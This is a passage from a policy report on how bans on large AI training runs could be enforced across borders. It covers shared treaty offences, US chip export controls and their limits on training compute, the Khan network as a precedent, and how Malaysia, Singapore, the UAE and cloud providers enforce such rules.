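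All three countries that ratified the convention changed how it applies to them, so the common offences already differed among its first members. Qatar refused to be bound by three articles on offences. Azerbaijan limited several offences, for example by punishing some only if they cause serious harm. Vietnam will use the convention for extradition only with countries that do the same, and will hold companies criminally liable only as far as its own code allows.

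### Holdouts, outdated definitions and abuse

One objection to a shared offence is that the major powers will not join. The MIRI draft accepts that they are not willing to today, but argues that a treaty has to start with the United States and China because an arrangement without both would not last. It estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries a couple of years before someone else did.

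The history of bribery law suggests that once a large country has restricted its own companies, it has a strong reason to persuade other countries to do the same. The United States banned foreign bribery on its own in 1977, and its companies complained that competitors were taking their business. In 1988 Congress called for negotiations with other countries, and the OECD convention followed in 1997. But the United States has not yet restricted AI training, and AI changes a great deal in much less than the twenty years it took to reach the bribery convention.

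A second objection is that any definition based on FLOP will soon be out of date. The MIRI draft estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just below 10^24 FLOP could achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. To address this, the draft would restrict research and let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days. Criminal law cannot change that fast, because people must be able to know the limit before they cross it.

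Members of a treaty could put the threshold in an annex and announce each change in advance, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with its lists of chemicals. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, the first such change since 1997, and the addition took effect the following year. The convention also bans any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, even if it is not on the lists. The equivalent for AI would be a test of what a model can do, which would raise the same problems of proof as the proposed US ban on superintelligence.

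A shared offence is open to abuse. Russia's proposed addition to the UN cybercrime convention would cover extremism, offences involving "historical content", the criminal use of AI, and any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computer systems. Democracies can stretch a broad offence too. American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014.

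The usual reply is to keep the offence narrow. Anjum and Abdalla recount that the EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint over the Russian and Chinese proposals, and that Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap before states add new crimes. An offence limited to training above a published threshold would be far harder to use against a journalist than one covering harmful uses of AI.

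But adopting any shared offence removes a protection against politically motivated extradition requests. Once C has the same law as A, it can no longer refuse such a request on the ground that the conduct is legal in C. It would have to rely on other grounds, such as the risk of persecution or an unfair trial. Many extradition treaties recognise these grounds, but they are harder to establish.

### The gaps that would remain

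A shared offence would close some of the escape routes described earlier almost completely. Moving a company's registration or its executives from one member country to another would achieve nothing. Even a country with no data centres could help by refusing to be a safe place for offenders to live, hold money or change planes. Such countries should be the easiest to recruit, because they would lose no business by joining.

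For that reason, a long list of members could be misleading. Fifty countries like C would make an executive's life much harder, and might deter those who value their freedom to travel, but the machines would keep running in B. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members under its draft agreement would not have to enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to stop them.

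The offence would also do little about a government that trains its own models, or a developer that has always been based outside the treaty's member countries and never needs to travel. A conviction leaves the finished model in existence, and copies may be in several countries. Members would need a separate power to seize and delete the files, and they would have to use it quickly.

The countries with large clusters to rent out have the most to lose by joining an agreement on a shared offence. Criminal law gives them a way to act against unauthorised training and hosting, but it doesn't give them an incentive to do so.

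## How far would export controls close the gaps?

Export controls can reach a country that has no AI law and has signed no treaty, because it still has to get its chips from abroad. Nearly all the most powerful AI chips depend on American designs, software or machinery, so the US government can withhold them from a host country or attach conditions to their use. So far it has used these controls mainly to keep computing power from Chinese companies. A French developer could rent a cluster in Malaysia to escape a training ban in France without breaking any US chip rule.

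### How American law follows a chip abroad

US export law still applies to controlled goods after they leave the United States. A Malaysian company that sends an Nvidia server on to Thailand is re-exporting it, and one that passes it to another company in Malaysia is making an "in-country transfer". Either may need a US licence.

The law also covers many goods that have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over a product made entirely abroad without American parts if its makers relied on American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". Since October 2023 the rule has applied to advanced chips sent anywhere in the world for a company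 whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

A host cannot easily escape the controls by making its own chips, because it would need foreign machines. Most of the critical tools come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. In December 2024 BIS, the US export-control agency, extended its authority over foreign-made tools to those containing any American chip. It told exporters to presume that every tool contains one.

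Other controls depend on the use or the user. An end-use control can apply even to ordinary goods. An American exporter has long needed a licence for almost anything it knows will go into a foreign nuclear weapons programme. The Entity List applies to named organisations, so a new company with the same owners is not automatically covered.

BIS tried to fix that weakness in September 2025 with a rule that applied the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule for a year that November. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) connects the suspension to trade talks in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earths. PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a regulatory tracker page that also lists later rules, reports that BIS has since extended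 the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS therefore had to name the related companies one by one when it blacklisted Megaspeed.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. No later amendment is known.

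A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered customers. Covered customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier also counts as knowing where its chips will go if it is aware that such a destination is highly likely.

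The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100 chips or 334 B200s to exceed the TPP limit. Large deals far exceed it. The 36,000 Blackwell chips in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would have about 108 times the permitted TPP if they were B200s.

The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), facilities count as linked if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads, even if the connection is only digital. A host therefore cannot stay within the limit by dividing one large service between several buildings. A licence can also be necessary when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that suppliers will have to examine customers more closely as a result.

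A company supplying servers to a data centre must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before going ahead. This puts most of the work on hardware suppliers, which BIS can punish far more easily than a data centre's foreign customers.

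Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". That threat will matter more to a host that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos a user sees, are exempt. This could help ByteDance, since TikTok relies on such a system. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, as A&O Shearman notes, so it does not apply to training a chatbot.

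A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher risk of diversion. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips. The exemption covers only this country-based licence, so an American cloud company in Johor is still subject to the limit on Chinese customers.

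The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment. Deals there that involve only preapproved companies need no licence, and BIS reviews licence applications for other deals with a presumption of approval.

BIS can also punish governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the possible consequences include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under US export law. A supplier state would need measures like these to press a host into enforcing an AI law, although their purpose here is to stop China from getting American computing power.

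### The claim that rental was already illegal

BIS claims that the October 2023 rule already covered rentals, based on a broad reading of the words "for an entity". In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them directly or indirectly, or if it remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS as telling companies that broke the requirement to submit a "voluntary self disclosure".

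Morrison Foerster call these claims about past deals "contestable". BIS's May 2026 guidance on the same 2023 requirement only confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Prosecutors would struggle to win a criminal case over the older rentals, because they would have to prove that a host wilfully broke a rule that most of the industry read differently. A civil fine does not require proof of intent. The more immediate effect may be that hosts and lenders become cautious, since any of them could be liable for business they thought was lawful.

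The older rule can also apply to rentals below the new rule's limit. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company is below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. But if the data centre has no other customers, the company uses more than half of the centre's capacity, so BIS would still expect a licence for the chips.

### How much training fits under the limit

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, while AI laws count the total number of operations in a training run. Time connects the two, because a small cluster can complete a large run if it works for long enough:

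time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, just under the limit. Each chip is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed, together they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| FLOP | What the threshold does | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
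| 10^22 | Triggers monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty | 9 hours |
| 10^24 | Lowest proposed ban, in the same draft | 39 days |
| 10^25 | Triggers notification in the EU; triggers the pause in the US superintelligence bill | 386 days |
| 10^26 | Triggers duties in California and New York | Over 10 years |
| 10^27 | Highest proposed ban | Over 100 years |

The limit would therefore do almost nothing to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3, three times that threshold, would take less than four months within the limit. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP last a year, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 1.3 million TPP, or 80 H100s. That is ten ordinary servers, so far more ordinary business customers would need a licence.

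The limit seriously delays a 10^25 FLOP training run but does not prevent it. A company in a competitive market would probably not spend 386 days training a model that rivals could overtake in the meantime, though someone who wanted a particular dangerous capability might be willing to wait. Finishing in three months would take about 3,250 H100s, more than four times the permitted number.

Runs of 10^26 FLOP are effectively out of reach. Even if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the run would take more than five years, and the chips would be obsolete long before it finished.

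Newer chips make little difference because the limit applies to their combined speed. A customer could rent 333 B200s instead of 757 H100s and would finish at about the same time. Better training methods matter more. At the rate of improvement the MIRI draft estimates, a run of a little over 10^24 FLOP in two years could match what a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves today. Either set of chips would need about 43 days to complete that smaller run.

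### Who could still train without permission

The rule would stop a large unauthorised run only if the developer was from China or another covered country. A British or Indian company could rent ten times the limit from the same data centre without a licence. A Chinese company would need a licence even for a run that every government concerned had approved.

Like the earlier rules, this one does not cover data centres inside the United States, as The National Law Review points out. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it would need a licence to rent in Johor, although other US laws or the host's own policy might stop it.

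The licences for the five countries come closer to a general control, because nearly every non-American buyer there has to apply. BIS could in principle require applicants to promise not to host unauthorised training. But American cloud companies do not need these licences, and they are among the companies best able to host a very large training run.

### Tying chips to permission to train

A control designed for unauthorised training would have to apply to customers of any nationality. A supplier would need a licence if it knew that its chips would go to a data centre that allowed training above a stated number of FLOP without a permit. The US government would also have to decide which countries' permits to recognise, because otherwise a permissive country could approve every training run.

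US law already ties some trade to other countries' rules. The Lacey Act, for instance, makes it an offence to import timber harvested illegally in its country of origin. A chip rule could apply the same principle to exports, by refusing them for training that breaks the law of the developer's home country.

The rule would need to count total use as well as speed. Cloud companies could report any customer billed for more than about 7 million H100-hours, which is what a 10^25 FLOP training run takes at 40% utilisation. Someone would then have to check which of those customers were training models.

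American regulators have tried parts of such a system. In 2024 BIS created a scheme under which approved foreign data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details about their customers and security, and that the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

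The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited relocation more directly than most other rules. Large companies from the United States and close allies could get a general approval to build data centres abroad, but could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of trusted countries. They also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips to a new country, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. The rule also controlled the export of some finished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

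BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished it along with the scheme for approved data centres. BIS could reuse much of the design, but it could not tell an authorised training run from an unauthorised one, because no country yet issues permits for training. A licensing law would have to come first, and the United States would find it hard to demand one from Malaysia without having its own.

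### Bills before Congress

Four American bills would change these controls in different ways.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS power over remote use of controlled chips | The House passed it in January 2026; no Senate vote is known |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | Introduced in May 2025; not known to have become law |
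| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other rivals | A House committee approved it in January 2026; not known to have become law |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | Ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable AI laws | Introduced in March 2026; no vote is known |

Any of them that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

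The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a stronger legal basis for controlling rentals. The November rule depends on someone exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip, and renting computing time does not move a chip. BIS treats a data centre's change of customers as an event that can require a licence, but a host could challenge that interpretation in court. The Act would give the agency explicit power over remote access, so it would not need to rely on that interpretation. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so support for closing the gap is broad, but the Senate does not seem to have acted.

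The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. A chip whose location can be verified would be much harder to divert to China unnoticed. But a developer who rents chips in Johor doesn't move them, so checking their location would not show who is training on them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales by having Congress review them, much as it reviews arms exports. It covers sales to China and similar countries, so it would do little about a training run by anyone else.

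Of the four, only Sanders's moratorium bill would make a country's access to chips depend on its AI law, so it comes closest to addressing jurisdictional arbitrage. But no government is known to have laws like those the bill demands. At first it would therefore cut off nearly every foreign buyer, including close allies, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers who had no other supplier. A version that temporarily exempted allies to give them time to pass such a law would be more credible. Neither version is likely to become law soon, because President Trump opposes restrictions on building data centres.

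### How the Khan network used weak export controls

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme for its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

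The network divided its work among countries. Its commercial centre was Dubai, a busy port with light regulation, and its members included Swiss, German, British and South African engineers and dealers. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge parts for about 13 million ringgit (then $3.4 million) and said it had not known what they were for. The Malaysian police accepted this in their report of February 2004.

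Weak export controls mattered to Khan, but so did skills and transport. Malaysia had precision engineers, and Dubai had shipping routes and banks. A country with weak controls but neither the skills nor the transport would have been of little use to him.

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying parts from Dubai to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. By then the network had operated for more than fifteen years and had already sold Iran the centrifuge design on which it built its enrichment programme.

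The legal consequences were mostly light. After Khan confessed on television, Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government kept him under house arrest for five years without letting foreign investigators question him. Malaysia detained the network's main Dubai organiser for four years without trial. A German court sentenced one supplier to five and a half years in prison. Three Swiss engineers from one family received sentences no longer than the time they had already served.

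Governments changed the rules afterwards. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, and in 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, added a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that could go to a weapons programme. The Emirates adopted an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. In July 2025, Malaysia used its law to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

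Suppliers should find AI chips easier to control than centrifuge parts. Dozens of engineering firms could make components for Khan, whereas most advanced AI chips come from one designer and one manufacturer. But governments do not agree about AI as they did about nuclear weapons technology, which nearly all of them already thought private companies should not sell. Even with that agreement, two of the countries that Khan had used took three and six years after his exposure to pass export-control laws.

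### Chips that suppliers can no longer withhold

A supplier has the most influence before it delivers. The November rule covers installed chips if their use changes, but the United States cannot remove them from a foreign building. It can still fine companies within its reach and cut off the host's future supply.

Losing access to new chips would quickly hurt a growing cloud company, but an existing cluster can keep working without them. Meta recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the cluster would lose about 9% of its chips in a year if every fault were permanent, and many are not. A host with 32,000 H100s could therefore complete several runs of 10^26 FLOP after its supply was cut off.

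Chinese chips weaken the threat further. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths of the H100's rated speed. About 40,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months if they matched the H100's utilisation, though Huawei's less mature software may not allow that. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was too few to supply China, let alone the world, but enough for several runs of that size.

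For now, Chinese developers want most Chinese-made chips, so a host that lost access to Nvidia's would have to compete with them for worse hardware. As Chinese production grows, the United States will gradually lose the ability to keep a host from getting enough hardware for a training run near today's thresholds, though its advantage at the largest scale should last longer.

The US also claims some authority over these chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break US export law, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The warning might deter a bank or cloud company with American business, but it would do little to deter a Chinese state company.

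Export controls are also limited by what BIS can inspect. It carries out roughly 1,500 checks abroad a year across all types of goods, and in recent years a single officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. An inspector can count chips but cannot tell from the racks who has used them. The November rule shifts much of this work to suppliers, who have an interest in making the sale.

More licences also mean more paperwork. When BIS withdrew special export privileges from three chip plants in China, it expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, according to PRIA. BIS now also has to review chip purchases by almost every non-American company in five countries.

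### Allies and policy reversals

The United States does not control every critical supplier. It restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands followed only in 2023, after months of negotiation. When BIS extended its authority over foreign-made tools in 2024, it exempted those two countries and others it expected to run their own controls. A control on unauthorised training would need the same partners, who would probably be less willing to help if it threatened their own AI companies.

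The AI Diffusion Rule shows how allies can react to a control that includes them. The rule aimed partly to limit China's access to foreign data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many chips the middle group, which included Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, could receive. After protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

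Policy on sales to China has also changed direction. On 13 January 2026, BIS moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 there from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the change as following an announcement by President Trump the month before. Buyers must pass customer checks, independent laboratories must test the chips, and the volume sold to China cannot exceed 50% of American sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Ten months after easing sales of the chip to China, the same administration required a licence to supply H200s to a Malaysian data centre that rents more than 757 of them to Chinese companies.

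The changes had different causes, including a trade deal, pressure from Nvidia and a scandal. But a host deciding whether to refuse a large customer will have noticed that one major rule never took effect, another has been suspended twice, and a third was announced with the claim that it was already three years old. The host may well conclude that the next rule will not last either.

These doubts would matter more for a training ban than for the present controls. The United States can tolerate some leakage to China if the aim is to slow a rival over several years. A ban on dangerous training has to be enforced without gaps, because a developer that already has a large cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP during a three-month lapse.

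## What makes host countries and cloud companies enforce such rules?

Governments that host AI data centres have mostly enforced other countries' rules when their own supply of chips or money depended on it. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that he could see no law under which to investigate a company that had bought AI chips for its own data centres. Six days later, after the United States announced its rule on renting chips abroad, he told operators to comply with American rules or not operate in Malaysia.

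A host would have much less reason to enforce a training ban adopted by France or Brazil, because neither country controls the supply of the best chips.

### What a host gains and what it risks

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. This was 35.2% of all the investment it approved, up from 0.4% in 2021. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion. Malaysia therefore has reasons not to offend either the United States or China, but it has more to lose by offending the United States.

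These figures overstate the benefit, because companies don't build everything a government approves, much of the money pays for imported chips, and a finished data centre employs few people. Data centres also place heavy demands on the power grid. Malaysia has approved 117 projects, though only 55 are running. All 117 could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand of roughly 20,000 in 2024. In February 2026 the prime minister said the government had stopped admitting new data centres unrelated to AI, to relieve pressure on the power grid and water supply (pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026)). The power shortage has therefore led Malaysia to favour the kind of site that could host a large training run.

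Lenders reacted to the American crackdown before any Malaysian law changed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* quotes bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, probably for up to six months. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* cites unconfirmed reports that suppliers have also paused or reduced chip shipments to Singapore while they study the new rule. A host country that wants to keep building has to satisfy lenders and suppliers, whatever its own law requires.

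### Malaysia

Malaysia at first left compliance to companies. In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was training models there on Nvidia chips, the trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled goods and that businesses could make their own decisions within Malaysian law. It also advised them to follow other countries' export controls to avoid sanctions (Malay Mail, *Miti reviewing trade compliance*, 2025).

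A month later the ministry introduced its permits for American AI chips leaving the country. The timing suggests trade pressure mattered. Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Washington had just told Malaysia to expect a 25% tariff and had warned it about rerouted goods.

After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms in November 2026, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them (The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The government announced no penalty for ignoring the advice, but an operator that ignored it would risk its own supply of chips.

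A planned Malaysian law would go further by requiring operators to disclose their locations, their largest cloud customers, the number of AI chips they import and the electricity they use. The government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027. But the disclosure duty will apply only to chips under US export control, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An operator could fill a data hall with Huawei chips and disclose none, so the law would do more to protect Malaysia's access to American chips than to reveal large training runs.

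The ministry does not yet know which Chinese customers its data centres serve. Outside estimates are of little help. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, while a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said TikTok accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings.

Electricity records would fill only part of this gap. They could expose an operator that had imported thousands of chips but used almost no power. But power use is an unreliable measure of how many chips a site has, because chips seldom draw their rated power and other equipment varies from site to site, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. Inspectors would have to count the chips, and Johari has not said whether they will.

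### Singapore

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes companies that use deceit to get round them. A minister said this in parliament in February 2025 (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*). Nine days later prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Police had raided 22 places after receiving an anonymous tip-off, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

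Prosecutors say the defendants told the alleged victims, the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus, that a Singapore company would be the end user. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had bought 917 of the servers for more than US$100 million. He faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges of acquiring criminal proceeds (Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*). The best-known defendant, Alan Wei, is contesting his charges (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*), and no convictions are known yet.

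These charges, like those against Huawei's finance chief, depend on a lie, so they would not apply to a company that openly rented a cluster to a developer escaping a foreign training ban.

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how much a host country that is willing to enforce such rules can depend on help from abroad. Singapore's police needed to know where the company's servers had gone after Malaysia, so they asked for records held abroad. The rules at stake were American, but according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help, and Super Micro gave limited cooperation. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations they were investigating. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Six other people remain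 under investigation, and none of them has been in Singapore since the investigation began (The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that Singapore has "no control, no visibility" over chips in other countries and cannot enforce American rules there (The Straits Times, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). He told The Straits Times and other local media that the government tracks how companies deploy advanced chips inside Singapore and can arrange for American officials to check them (The Straits Times, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

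Singapore also has a licensing system that it could adapt to AI training. Under a law passed in October 2026, about two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need a licence, and the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its Singapore turnover (Lee, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, 2026). The licence requirement starts at 3 megawatts of computing equipment, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). That is enough to power roughly 2,000 H100s, which would take about five months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The law concerns security, reliability and energy use, but it already covers most sites where such a run would be practical.

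### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates accepted security conditions to get chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under an agreement in which both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had also agreed to remove Huawei equipment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

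Making each shipment depend on how the host handled the last one gives it a stronger reason to cooperate than a threat made after delivery. This approach also suits a country whose government is close to the main operator and can make promises on its behalf. Malaysia's government would have to get dozens of private operators to keep such a promise.

But these conditions, like the other chip rules, are aimed at China. Unless the US government changed them, an American developer could escape a future pause at home by renting data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi.

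### What an operator can know about its customers

A cloud company can check a customer's identity and owners, see who pays, and count the chips and hours, all without reading the customer's code or data. A customer that rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days uses 8.6 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's notification threshold. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, the customer could not have reached 10^26 FLOP. The company could then ask whether the job was a training run and, if so, whether the customer had a permit.

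A cloud provider would still have to trust some of what its customers report. Heim and colleagues note that a provider cannot currently confirm what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine processes it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. A provider also cannot see what its customers rent elsewhere, so a regulator would have to add up reports from several providers.

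Colocation operators know much less than cloud companies. They supply the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was one such tenant. Its landlord could measure its electricity use, but only Speedmatrix knew who was renting its chips. An analyst told The Jakarta Post that most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. If a law put the same duty on colocation operators and cloud companies, the operators would have to provide records they do not have.

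In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies and other compute providers. Governments and Nvidia have since adopted parts of each, though almost always to control who gets American chips.

| Role | What the provider would do | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Security conditions on Emirati chip deals; security standards for larger data centres in Singapore |
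| Record keeper | Record who uses how much computing power | Disclosure planned in Malaysia; a US rule for cloud companies proposed in 2024, with no final version known |
| Verifier | Check identities and the type of work | Ownership checks under the US rule of November 2026; no check for a training permit |
| Enforcer | Refuse or cut off customers who break the rules | Limits in Nvidia's contracts; Malaysian advice to refuse seven blacklisted firms |

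Nvidia's contracts go further than most laws. The Straits Times reports that the company requires its cloud partners to provide information about their customers and to keep Chinese business below half. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* adds that partners must join Nvidia's tracking system to keep their official status. Both articles describe the limit as a share of all services, but The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives it as 49% of new business.

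Either version falls just short of the 50% share at which BIS claims its 2023 rule already required a licence, and would do little to limit training. If the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance's Malaysian cluster were B200s, 49% of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two and a half months. Nvidia can enforce its terms by refusing to sell more chips, which a cloud company may fear more than a fine. But Nvidia profits from every sale and can drop the terms whenever it likes.

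Johari, of Malaysia's government, has asked Nvidia to be open about its buyers so that the country can enforce its own rules, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

### What a host should have to know to be guilty

If a host is guilty only when it knew that a run was unauthorised, it has a reason not to ask. Strict liability, at the other extreme, would make the host liable whatever it knew. A safe harbour would protect a host that had carried out the checks the law prescribes.

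A simple example with invented figures shows the difference. A host would earn $20 million from a rental and would always pay a $600 million fine if the run turned out to be unauthorised. Checks cost $1 million. For a familiar customer, the chance of an unauthorised run is 2% without checks and 0.5% if the customer passes them. For a customer with hidden owners, the corresponding chances are 10% and 4%.

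| Rule | Familiar customer | Customer with hidden owners |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | Accepts without checks | Accepts without checks |
| Strict liability | Checks, then accepts | Refuses |
| Strict liability with a safe harbour | Checks, then accepts | Checks, then accepts |

Under strict liability, checking the familiar customer costs $1 million and cuts the expected fine from $12 million to $3 million. The host would refuse the other customer, because even after the checks the expected fine would be $24 million, more than the rental earns. Some customers refused this way would be lawful start-ups with complicated investors. The safe harbour allows hosts to accept them, but it leaves a 4% chance of an unauthorised run and gives the host no reason to look beyond the prescribed checks. Strict liability would also do little to deter a host worth only $30 million, which would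 take both customers.

Courts can also use standards in between. In the Singapore server case, the police allege that two companies had "reasonable grounds to believe" the servers were proceeds of crime. Under that standard, a host could not escape liability by ignoring obvious warning signs, such as a new company with no products that wanted 30,000 chips for three months.

A workable law could reserve prison for people who knew of a banned run or deliberately avoided finding out, since prison would be hard to justify for a manager who had merely missed a sign. It could fine companies that failed to make the required checks, even if no banned run took place. Corporate liability could follow Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A hosting company should lose this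 defence if it learns of a banned run and does not report it. A colocation landlord could meet its duty by identifying its tenant and requiring the tenant to check its own customers.

### Pressure from a public list

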